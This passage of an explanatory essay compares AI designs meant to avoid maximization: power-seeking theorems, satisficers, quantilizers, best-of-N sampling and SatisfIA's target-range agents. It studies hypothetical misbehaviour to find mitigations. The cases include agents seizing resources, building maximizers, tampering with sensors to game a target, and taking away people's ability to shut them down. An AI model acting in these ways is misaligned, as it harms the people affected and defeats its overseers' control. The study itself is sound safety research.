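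Turner and Tadepalli's theorem replaces two with any number n. Suppose that for every utility function that makes the agent favour a small set of outcomes, n different permutations of its values make the agent favour a larger set instead, and that the resulting functions are all different. Then among all the permuted versions of any utility function, at least n times as many make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller.

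This n can be huge. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple, that chooses which screen it will be looking at after 1,000 steps. For a maximizer, n is the number of screens it can reach only by leaving the first room, divided by the number it can reach by staying, rounded down. The screen changes with the score, inventory and room, so the agent can reach vastly more screens only by leaving than it can by staying.

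The result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options, including rules that minimize expected utility and rules that accept a plan only if its expected utility is exactly 1. Turner concludes that no rule of this type avoids the tendency, wherever its threshold is set.

### What the theorem assumes

The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, each obtained by relabelling outcomes. Turner admits that real environments often lack this exact symmetry, but he expects the tendency to persist without it. Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. Turner adds that the theorems do not account for the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

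The agent also has to be good at reaching the outcome it chooses. If Pac-Man picks his moves at random, a ghost soon eats him. He tends to survive only if he picks a random final outcome and then steers towards it. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards for collecting items can redirect it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so more likely to seek power.

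In the theorem, "most" refers to a count of permuted utility functions that gives each one equal weight, regardless of how likely a designer is to choose it. For a designer, this is the most important assumption. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say that their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, bases much of his criticism on this point. He mainly addresses the earlier theorem for optimal agents, which relies on the same kind of counting. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the true moral values, the agent should not help her, but nobody would conclude from this that an agent with even moderately good morals is likely to hurt her. Designers choose utility functions with some care, and Thorstad says that anyone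 who thinks the designers will fail has to argue for that separately.

Thorstad also thinks that the theorems prove too little. They show that agents tend to keep their options open, but not that agents would permanently disempower humanity to do so. The theorems are even compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it regards that as the best outcome.

One of his examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the theorem could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do. Or the defender could accept the conclusion, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents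 harmless. Adding states also changes the result for the satisficer in the table. If Pac-Man had three ways to die instead of one, his average chance of surviving would fall from two-thirds to two-fifths.

The old lady is less reassuring when the agent is a satisficer that chooses at random. Suppose that its planner lists 1,000 ways to get a car painted, that all of them meet the 0.95 threshold, and that 990 of them begin with seizing a paint factory. The agent will seize the factory 99% of the time, even though the designer chose the utility function carefully and nobody permuted anything. Turner's post makes a version of this argument about an AI that just chooses a plan leading to at least 100 paperclips. He says that most of the paths open to a capable AI require it to gain a lot of power first. The argument assumes that the agent chooses uniformly from its list, and Dreamland shows how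 much the result then depends on how somebody drew up the list.

### Replacing the random choice

Jobst Heitzig of SatisfIA has replied to Turner that the agent doesn't have to choose at random. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces agents that can instead use SatisfIA's safety criteria, which could include how much power a plan gives the agent.

Heitzig also doubted that Turner had proved his claim about every rule based on expected utility, and suspected that the proof relied on uniform random choice. He seems to be wrong about this, because an appendix to Turner and Tadepalli's paper has a theorem covering any rule that depends only on expected utilities, random or not. But his main reply still holds. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that also considers how much power a plan would give it, because that agent is using something besides expected utility. Turner's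 own list of ways out includes decision procedures with a built-in bias towards low-power outcomes, such as imitating people.

Suppose Pac-Man applies such a safety criterion to the outcomes in the table, choosing the passing outcome that leaves him the least power. He then dies whenever death passes. With a threshold of 7, death passes in two of the six cases, so he survives in four. With a threshold of 4, he survives in only two. Lowering the threshold made no difference to the average when he chose at random, but with the safety criterion it halves his chance of surviving, because more outcomes pass.

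Measuring power is much harder outside a game with three outcomes. Heitzig suggests counting the states that the agent could reach, but expects that an exact count may take too much computation, and SatisfIA has been studying approximations. An agent that minimizes an approximate measure of its own power will favour plans for which the measure underestimates that power. Arbital describes the same weakness in minimizing impact.

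## The case for limiting the search: quantilizers

A satisficer may carry out any plan that passes its threshold, however strange. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed limiting the agent's search instead. Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions, so it can make an unusual action more likely than usual, but by no more than a fixed factor.

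MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates. The AI could do this by giving people some other fatal illness, and a maximizer will choose that plan if it scores highest and nobody has forbidden it. A quantilizer that draws on human behaviour will hardly ever choose it, because people hardly ever choose such plans.

### The rule and its bound

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let q be a fraction such as 0.1. An "action" here can be a whole policy. The procedure is easiest to picture on a line of length 1:

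1. Give each action a segment of the line as long as its base probability.
2. Arrange the segments from the highest expected utility to the lowest.
3. Keep the first q of the line, cutting a segment in two if necessary.
4. Pick a point at random on the part that remains, and take the action whose segment contains it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the resulting probabilities, in effect, as

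> Q(a) = γ(a)/q for every action ranked above the cut
>
> Q(a) = 0 for every action ranked below it

and the action at the cut gets whatever probability is left. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it ends up always taking the best action that the base distribution contains.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. The remaining part of the line has length q, and action a takes up a length of at most γ(a) within it, so the chance of landing on a is at most γ(a)/q.

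A limit on harm follows directly. Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the stated goal ignores and which is never negative. Then

> expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

In expectation, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as ordinary behaviour, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designer doesn't have to know what the harms are or which actions cause them.

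### The pink car again

Suppose that people whose job is to paint the car do nothing half the time, choose plan A with probability 0.498999, plan B with probability 0.001, and plan C, which is to build a separate maximizer, with probability 0.000001. The agent ranks the plans by their chance of producing a pink car. Plan C does 1,000 units of harm and the others do none, but the agent doesn't know this.

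For a 0.1-quantilizer, C takes up 0.000001 of the top tenth, B takes up 0.001, and A gets the remaining 0.098999. Dividing by 0.1 gives the probabilities in the third row:

| q | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Chance of a pink car | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.498999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.4800 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.997998 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.9601 | 0.002 |
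| 0.1 | 0 | 0.98999 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.9604 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.9990 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99999 | 1,000 |

At q = 0.1, expected harm rises from 0.001 to 0.01. This is the full tenfold increase that the bound allows, because all the harm comes from the top-ranked plan. The chance of a pink car doubles, from 48% to 96%. A maximizer would choose C and do 1,000 units of harm.

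In this example, q = 0.1 is a poor choice. Nearly all the improvement comes from ruling out doing nothing, and q = 0.5 is enough for that. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success but multiplies the expected harm by five.

### Limiting selection instead of success

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but a quantilizer has no target probability of success. It limits how far it departs from ordinary behaviour and accepts whatever chance of success results. If people painted the car successfully only once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer would succeed about 1% of the time and would not try any harder. If people already succeeded 99% of the time, it would still discard the worst nine-tenths of their attempts.

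A designer can combine a threshold with a quantilizer by having the agent draw plans from the base distribution and discard any whose probability of success is below θ. The result is a quantilizer whose q equals the proportion of ordinary behaviour that reaches θ. This also answers the objection that a satisficer's choice is undefined, because the remaining plans keep the relative weights that people give them.

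A small increase in θ can remove nearly all the protection that the base distribution provides, though, and the designer may not notice how small q has become. At θ = 0.95, half of ordinary behaviour passes, so q is 0.5. At θ = 0.97, only plans B and C pass, and q falls to about 0.001. At θ = 0.9995, q is one in a million, and the agent always builds the maximizer.

### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best agent for a designer who knows very little about hidden costs. This designer knows that no cost is negative and that ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of at most k, but doesn't know which actions are costly. The designer wants the agent's expected cost to be at most k/q, whatever the costs turn out to be. Among all agents that meet this requirement, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

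To see why, suppose that an agent takes action a with probability S(a). In the worst case, all the hidden cost comes from a, with c(a) = k/γ(a). Ordinary behaviour then has an expected cost of k, and the agent's is k × S(a)/γ(a). This stays within k/q only if S(a) is at most γ(a)/q. The same limit applies to every other action, since any of them might be the costly one. The agent therefore gets the most utility by following the quantilizer's rule, which is to give the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, until no probability is left.

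An action that never occurs in the base distribution has a ceiling of zero, because its cost could be unlimited without affecting k. Carey notes that this is a problem for many methods that mix imitation with optimization. For example, a method might score each action partly on its reward and partly on how human it looks, then take the action with the highest total. If the actions form a continuous range, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the method has no guarantee.

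Limiting KL divergence, as Marklund and colleagues do, also gives weaker protection against rare disasters. In *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor places both limits in one family of measures. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base probabilities, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But an agent limited only to 3.3 bits of KL divergence could choose plan C a fifth of the time, 200,000 times as often as people do, if it otherwise behaved like them.

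The theorem favours quantilizers less if the designer knows more than it assumes. A designer who knew that plan C was the harmful one could forbid it. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers the theorem the important part of Taylor's work, but adds that KL limits are optimal under other criteria.

Another commenter there asks whether the agent should skip the top and sample from the 85th to the 95th percentile. This would work for the pink car, where the agent would always choose plan A. Under Taylor's assumptions, skipping the top only loses utility, because the hidden cost is no more likely to be there than anywhere else. Someone who expects the proxy's errors to be concentrated at the top has extra information and could reasonably use it.

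### Hidden benefits

Taylor's theorem assumes that whatever the stated goal leaves out is bad. Carey asks what happens without this assumption. In Carey's model, true performance is the stated reward U plus an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. People's demonstrations have an average implicit reward of at least −k. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on what else the designer knows about I:

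| Limits on the implicit reward I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | average U of the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Imitating or maximizing, whichever guarantees more | average U of people − k, or highest U − c |
| None | Imitating | average U of people − k |

The first row with c = 0 is Taylor's case. Quantilizers lose their advantage in the other rows because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. Suppose doing nothing about the car has a hidden benefit of 100 and plan A has a hidden harm of 100. People do each about half the time, so the hidden effects average close to zero and nothing seems wrong. A 0.5-quantilizer drops the option of doing nothing, so it causes the harm without the benefit.

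When losses are capped at c but benefits have no cap, a quantilizer can lose as much as a maximizer, and its stated reward is lower. For example, if c = 0.1, k = 0.05 and a pink car is worth 1, maximizing guarantees 0.90, a 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 0.86, and imitation guarantees 0.43. If c is 1,000 and k is 0.001, imitation guarantees 0.479, while a maximizer could end up at −999.

It seems reasonable to assume that ordinary behaviour has no enormous hidden benefits when the task is painting a car. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent that runs a company or advises a government, because its ordinary actions have long-term effects that could be very good or very bad. Imitation may then be the only strategy with any guarantee. After experiments on three simulated tasks, Carey concluded that quantilizing may still be useful in practice in many cases where the theory gives no guarantee.

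### Setting q

Carey's first row suggests a way to choose q. If c = 0, the designer can pick the q that maximizes average U minus k/q. Suppose a unit of harm cancels out the value of one pink car, so k is 0.001. The guarantee is then 0.479 for imitation, 0.958 at q = 0.5, 0.950 at q = 0.1, and just below zero at q = 0.001, so the best choice is 0.5. If k were only 0.00001, the best q would be about 0.001, and the agent would nearly always choose plan B.

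Finding k is difficult. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen objects that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen would instead measure how reliable the agent's idea of utility is, and use that to set how much the agent optimizes.

Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The designer tests this distribution on ordinary policies that weren't used in training, and uses the results to set an upper limit on its average error. Adding a constant keeps the error from being negative, so the quantilizer bound applies to it. If the agent moves from ordinary policies to a selected fraction q of them, the limit on the average error grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The agent considers every utility function that fits within this larger limit and chooses the distribution of policies with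 the best worst case, so it can optimize more when its estimate of utility is more reliable.

Taylor had already shown that the best distribution is always a quantilizer if the designer measures error as the average distance between estimated and true utility. Gillen instead measures error by how much probability the agent gives to the true utility. The best distribution can then also leave out the policies with the highest estimated utility, when the agent has evidence that its estimates for them are noisier.

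The available bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites an upper bound of 16% on the error of a program for reading handwritten digits, when its true error is around 1.8%. An agent that relied on such a bound would be much more cautious than necessary, and Gillen admits that people will be tempted to bypass the limit.

Rare disasters cause the opposite problem. A test on 10,000 ordinary attempts at painting the car would have a 99% chance of never including plan C, so the designer could easily estimate the hidden harm as zero. Gillen's formalism avoids unlimited harms by putting all true utilities between 0 and 1, but the designer still has to decide how a ruined county compares with an unpainted car.

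### Where the ordinary actions come from

*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests getting the base distribution by asking many people to do the task and training an AI to generate the sorts of things they would do. Such a quantilizer copies people's faults as well as their restraint. For example, if one person in 1,000 would cheat, and cheating scores highest, a 0.001-quantilizer always cheats.

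The base distribution also limits what the agent can achieve. In Taylor's example, a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way the person does. If the AI learns to fill in grids by imitating the person, its imitations will usually be wrong. If one in a million is right, a 0.1-quantilizer would solve the puzzle at most once in 100,000 attempts. The designer could lower q to one in a million, or use a weaker limit such as KL divergence, but either change gives up most of the assurance that the AI is working in a human way.

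An artificial base distribution can be much worse than a human one. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers in their work on power-seeking, but their version uses a uniform base distribution over the available outcomes. For Pac-Man, a uniform distribution puts two-thirds of the probability on surviving before the quantilizer selects anything. If the base distribution had him die 98% of the time, he would survive at most 4% of the time under a 0.5-quantilizer, whatever its utility function.

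The result of a uniform draw depends on how someone wrote the list, as with Thorstad's Dreamland. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* compares this to children who earn points for trying new foods and argue that a trivial change makes a food new. A superintelligence might fill most of the list with slight variations on one dangerous action. If the probabilities come from people instead, the variations together still have only plan C's probability of one in a million.

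Even a faithful model of human behaviour does not make a quantilizer safe if that behaviour is already dangerous. A tenfold increase in expected harm can be acceptable only when the original harm is small. MIRI lists this as a weakness of the design, noting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Ten choices in a row

Quantilizers also do badly when they make many choices separately. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices, each one can make an action ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

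Suppose seizing a paint factory takes ten steps, people take each step with probability 0.1, and each step is the highest-ranked action when it comes up. People would complete all ten steps with probability 10⁻¹⁰, while the quantilizer would always complete them.

The bound compounds like this only when harm depends on the combination of choices. If the agent has to paint ten cars and the harm from each adds up, expected harm still rises by a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.1.

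A designer could keep the total factor at ten by using a larger q for each choice. For ten choices, q would have to be about 0.79, so no single choice could make an action more than 1.26 times as likely, which leaves very little room for improvement. The designer could instead quantilize once, over complete policies. The factory seizure would then have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹.

Choosing a complete policy at the start is impractical for most real jobs. Gillen suggests that the agent could instead sample its first action from the selected distribution of policies, then sample each later action given the ones before it. If done exactly, this gives the same probabilities as choosing the whole policy at once. But to calculate the probability of a first action, the agent has to know how all the policies that begin with that action would score, and for a long job it could only estimate this.

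Vanessa Kosoy has developed a more systematic extension. The agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a known reward, and its actions affect which state comes next. The hidden penalty depends on the state and is never negative. Ordinary behaviour has an average penalty of at most 1, with later times given less weight. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case, where each unit of penalty cancels η units of reward.

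In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. The agent therefore maximizes

> expected reward − η × (the largest value, over all states, of the agent's share of time in a state ÷ the ordinary share of time in it)

Kosoy calls the result a quantilal policy. It may spend extra time in useful states, but its penalty depends on the largest increase. If the state includes a record of the steps taken so far, then "all ten steps taken" is a state of its own. People almost never reach that state, so an agent that always reached it would have an enormous ratio and therefore an enormous penalty. This way, the penalty accounts for risk that builds up over ten separate choices.

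Finding such a policy is not much harder than ordinary planning. If the weight on later times shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the policy can depend on the current state alone, though it may have to randomize. *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy's follow-up, shows how to find it by linear programming in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The program chooses how much time the policy spends on each action in each state, and the policy enters only states that ordinary behaviour also enters.

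However, the problem can grow quickly. A record of ten yes-or-no steps can multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. Kosoy's method also requires a known environment whose current state the agent can see. The method assumes that penalties are never negative, so Carey's objection about hidden benefits applies to it too.

### Quantilizing a language model

A language model is already a distribution that a program can sample from, so approximating a quantilizer for short responses is fairly easy. A common method, best-of-N, draws N responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this method returns only responses that the original model produced, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how common the exploit is and how many responses it draws. If an exploit is as rare as plan C, ten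 draws will include it about once in 100,000 times, which is how often a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it. A million draws will include it 63% of the time.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a variant in which extra draws don't add to this risk. They look for the distribution that maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty for making responses more than M times as likely as they are under the original model. The solution is to sample from the original model's best 1/M of responses, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. A program can approximate this by drawing N responses and returning a random one from the best N/M. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the top 100, and no response becomes more than ten times as likely, whereas best-of-1,000 could make a response almost 1,000 times as likely.

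Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its response beats one from the original model. Errors in the reward model can reduce the win rate by an amount that grows with M in their variant and roughly with N in best-of-N. They expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where people can tune N, since it performs about as well and their variant also needs tuning.

It is less clear how to build a useful agent this way. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a 2026 discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of training AIs to avoid risk said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A system can easily draw 1,000 answers to a question and score them, but an agent can't carry out a month-long project 1,000 times and keep one of the results. It would have to score plans before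 acting on them, and its predictions would be another source of error.

### The bits objection

One critic rejects quantilizers, arguing that a q-quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. Safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and found the idea unsatisfactory. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail for the same reason.

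The first half of the argument for equivalence is that a restricted optimizer can do as well as a quantilizer. In a long numbered list of strategies sampled from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to the best fraction q, so the optimizer will almost certainly find one by checking a few times 1/q entries. It can specify that strategy by its number, which takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

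Second, a quantilizer can do as well as a restricted optimizer. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, a strategy that takes n bits to describe has probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ then does at least as well as that strategy.

The first half seems right and is a useful way to think about how much a quantilizer optimizes. An optimizer that chooses the best of four plans by human painters contributes 2 bits, and the painters contribute the rest. But the comparison with restricted outputs is misleading, because two bits that select among human plans are much safer than two bits that could launch one of four programs the AI designed itself.

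The second half fails for a human base distribution, because people don't choose plans by how short their descriptions are. "Build a maximizer" takes very few words, yet in the pink-car example people do it once in a million times. The equivalence also ignores a constant number of bits, which matters little for comparing performance but a great deal for safety. A constant of 20 bits can make plan C about a million times as likely.

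## The case for aiming at a target range

A satisficer can still maximize its expected utility, because a threshold sets only a minimum. Some researchers have proposed adding a maximum, so that a range-targeting agent fails if its expected utility is either too high or too low.

### Two limits instead of one

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong describes agents that maximize f(E(U)), where E(U) is the expected utility of a policy and f is neither wholly increasing nor wholly decreasing. The simplest such f is 1 inside a target range and 0 outside it.

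In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and expected utility has to fall between 4 and 6. Chance removes one of the three actions, each with equal probability, and the agent chooses between the other two. A policy has to state what the agent picks from each possible pair, so there are eight policies that involve no randomizing:

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Between 4 and 6? | At least 4? |
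|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | no | no |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | no | no |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | no | no |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | no | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | no | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | no | yes |

A maximizer follows the policy in the last row. A satisficer with a threshold of 4 accepts five of the policies, including the maximizer's. The range-targeting agent accepts only two, and both are odd. In one, it picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, so its choices form a cycle.

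Choosing at random from each pair also gives an expected utility of 5, so the agent accepts that too. An expected utility maximizer that accepted choosing at random would have to be indifferent between all eight policies, but this agent rejects six of them. Armstrong concludes that no utility function would make a maximizer accept the same policies as this agent.

The satisficer's rule can be written in the same form, with a function g that is 0 below θ and 1 from θ upwards. This g never falls as expected utility rises, so

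> if E(U | p) > E(U | q), then g(E(U | p)) ≥ g(E(U | q))

A satisficer can always behave like a maximizer, because it may choose policy p over policy q whenever a maximizer would. This isn't true of an agent that maximizes Armstrong's f, because raising expected utility from 5 to 8.33 lowers f from 1 to 0.

A target range only works if its upper end is below the best the agent could do. If the highest attainable expected utility were 5.5, the agent could maximize and still be in range. For a probability of success, the upper end must be below 1. In the pink-car example, a range of 0.95 to 0.97 permits plan A, which succeeds with probability 0.96, and rules out plans B and C if the agent simply carries them out.

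Aiming at a target range makes the agent less reliable. If a better spray gun raised plan A's chance of success to 0.98, the agent would have to leave the car unpainted about one time in a hundred to stay in range, which few customers would want.

A commenter asked Armstrong what would stop the agent from gathering resources to raise its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong answered that nothing would stop it, but it has no need to. If the target range is 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of a utility of 1 already puts expected utility in range, at 0.9. Allowing for faulty sensors or mistakes in the agent's own calculations might lower that to 0.89, which is still in range. The agent therefore has no reason to keep recounting like Bostrom's paperclip AI.

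That answer depends on applying f to the average. An agent that maximizes E(f(U)) would keep checking, as the capped maximizer does.

### Mixing an extreme plan with an idle one

Armstrong also raises the main objection to his own design. The agent can hit the range by mixing an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one. Suppose that with probability 0.96 it carries out plan C, which builds a separate maximizer, and otherwise it does nothing. The chance of a pink car is then 0.96 × 0.99999, or just under 0.96, well inside the range. On average the agent uses 960,000 units of resources, compared with one unit for plan A. Armstrong admits that a range-targeting agent "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect.

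One commenter suggested adding a range for the variance, which measures how widely the results spread around their average. This would help when the goal is an amount. Tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 10 has a variance of 25, while choosing 5 has a variance of zero, so a limit of 1 would rule out the coin toss. It doesn't help with the car, because when a job either succeeds or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), which depends only on the probability of success, p. The variance is about 0.038 for both plan A and the mixture.

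Applying the range to each outcome instead of the average would also rule out some mixtures. At the railway junction, the agent values a crash at 1.0 and the safe straight route at 0.9. A range of 0.85 to 0.95 on each outcome admits the straight route and excludes the crash, whereas any threshold that admits the straight route also admits the crash. If the range applied to the average, the agent could crash the trains two times out of three and turn only train 2, which it values at 0.7, the rest of the time, for an average of 0.9.

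So the designer has to choose between two problems. If the range applies to each outcome, the agent avoids the crash but tries to become as certain as possible. If the range applies to the average, the agent can stop trying to become more certain, but it may gamble on extremes. Neither version would help if the agent had mistakenly valued the crash at 0.9.

### Passing a target on

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed working algorithms that aim at target ranges, which it calls "aspirations". For example, an AI that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. A call for volunteers, *SatisfIA*, gives a smaller example, in which an AI butler makes 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C. It may take at most ten minutes and spend at most $1, and it must succeed with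 at least 95% probability. This probability threshold has no upper limit. The upper limits apply to the tea, time and money, where they are much easier to justify than on reliability.

Meeting a target for an average is easy if safety doesn't matter. The agent can find the policies that give the highest and lowest possible averages, then choose between them with a suitably weighted coin, as in Armstrong's mixture. Heitzig's team points out that an AI asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet its target for mean temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

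The team's algorithm looks for moderate actions instead. In its simplest form, the agent has to make the expected total of one quantity, such as apples bought, equal a target:

1. For every state, work out the lowest and highest expected total that any policy could still achieve from there. This is the state's feasible range. Do the same for every action.
2. Give each action a target of its own, which is the current target if the action's feasible range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
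3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
4. Carry out the action, then give the new state a target at the same relative height in its own feasible range.

Suppose the current target is 6, and the agent picks one action with a feasible range of 0 to 4 and another with a range of 7 to 10. Their targets are 4 and 7, so the agent takes the second action two-thirds of the time.

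For the last step, suppose an action leads with equal odds to a state with a feasible range of 0 to 5 or one with a range of 5 to 10. The action's own range is the average of these, 2.5 to 7.5. A target of 6 lies (6 − 2.5)/5 = 0.7 of the way up. The two states therefore get these targets:

> 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5
>
> 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5

These average 6, as they should. The method works in general because an action's range is the average of the ranges that follow it, so targets set the same proportion of the way up each of those ranges average to the action's target.

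The agent doesn't try to make up for bad luck. In the poorer state it aims for 3.5 even though it could get 5. An agent with a live switch would recompute its chances in that state and work harder.

The agent rescales its target proportionally only after seeing the result of its action, because rescaling while it compares actions can make it miss the target. Suppose an agent can buy up to one apple a day for two days and has a target of one apple. Under the rule above, it keeps the target of one whichever action it takes on the first day, and ends up with exactly one apple. If it also rescaled the target when comparing actions, it would toss a coin each day and end up with none or two half the time.

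If the agent's model of the world is correct and the first target is feasible, the expected total is guaranteed to equal the target, or to fall within it if the target is an interval. This guarantee applies only to the average, so any single attempt can still miss.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. The set of feasible combinations can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works inside a simpler shape, which is a triangle when there are two quantities. Each corner is the expected result of a known policy. At each step the agent freely proposes an action, then mixes in others to cancel any drift away from the target. It gives the freely proposed action as much probability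 as the target allows.

With several quantities, a designer can also limit the probabilities of particular events. The agent might need at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car and at most a 0.001 chance of building a maximizer. These limits rule out both plan C and the mixture, but the designer has to think of the harmful event in advance.

As a side effect, a satisficer using this algorithm maximizes in fewer situations than an ordinary satisficer would. An agent's interval can't get wider as the agent moves from state to state, so an agent that starts with only a lower limit can reach a state with a wider feasible range and acquire an upper limit there, below the best it could do.

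### Choosing among actions that fit

The agent still has to choose the candidate actions in step 3, and the project uses this freedom to apply its safety criteria. These criteria are easy to get wrong. The researchers tested two simple ones on an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. The first criterion favours actions that keep the target near the middle of the feasible range. The agent picks six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rests. The second favours small daily changes in the number of apples. The agent does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria lead to the extreme days the researchers had hoped to avoid, because they take only the next step into account.

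*Non-maximizing policies* therefore proposes criteria that account for longer-term effects. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state. If the agent can choose between eight futures, each certain to follow if chosen, the disordering potential is 3 bits. With a million such futures, it is about 20 bits. Avoiding states with a high score should keep the agent from acquiring a lot of control, even control it has no plans to use. Another criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, which it could learn by watching people.

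The paper advises against simply minimizing any of these scores, because an agent that did so would exploit their flaws. Instead, the agent should choose at random, weighting each action by e^(−β × risk score) so that riskier actions are less likely. The paper argues that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The chance that the agent picks a harmful action depends on β and on how many harmful actions there are. Suppose plan A has a risk score of 1, and the agent can also choose from a million variants of plan C, each with a score of 20. At β = 0.5, each variant is about 13,000 times less likely than plan A, but the agent still picks one of them about 99% of the time. At β = 1, it does so only about 0.6% of the time. A higher β helps as long as the risk score is right, but it also moves the agent closer to minimizing the score, which the paper's approach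 is meant to avoid.

The criteria seem to improve safety more than the upper end of the range does. Without them, the agent may mix plan C with doing nothing. The criteria would give even an agent with only a lower limit a reason to prefer plan A.

### Why the project rejects satisficing

The SatisfIA team rejects plain satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective function for which more is better, and only stops before maximizing it. The team thinks this leaves the agent open to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure usually stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They therefore want goals that don't refer to an objective function.

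This argument is only partly convincing. A range removes the pressure to push a measure ever higher, which matters if the worst errors are at the top, as they are at the railway junction. But a range is still a target for a measure, so an AI that has to keep recorded temperatures within two degrees could tamper with the thermometers. The energy-grid agent that raises its sensor limits to avoid outages could do the same to bring the number of outages within a range.

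Critics also object that a modest goal can still bring an agent into conflict with people. One imagines an AI whose goal is to get a few trillion paperclips and no more. People would shut it down if they knew about the goal, so the surest way to get the paperclips might be to take away people's ability to interfere.

A range-targeting agent doesn't need the plan most likely to succeed, so the objection doesn't always apply, but it does when people are likely to interfere. Suppose they would stop the agent 20% of the time if they could. Any plan that leaves them able to stop it then succeeds at most 80% of the time, so an agent that needs at least a 95% chance of success has to make them less likely to stop it. Lowering the upper end of the range doesn't change this.

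Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He replied that an AI's goals ultimately come from tasks people give it, so it should refuse tasks that conflict with what other people want. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject almost all maximizing goals, so he studies how an AI could safely fulfil the others. On this view, target ranges aren't enough to make an AI safe, though they may be necessary.

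### From target ranges to human power

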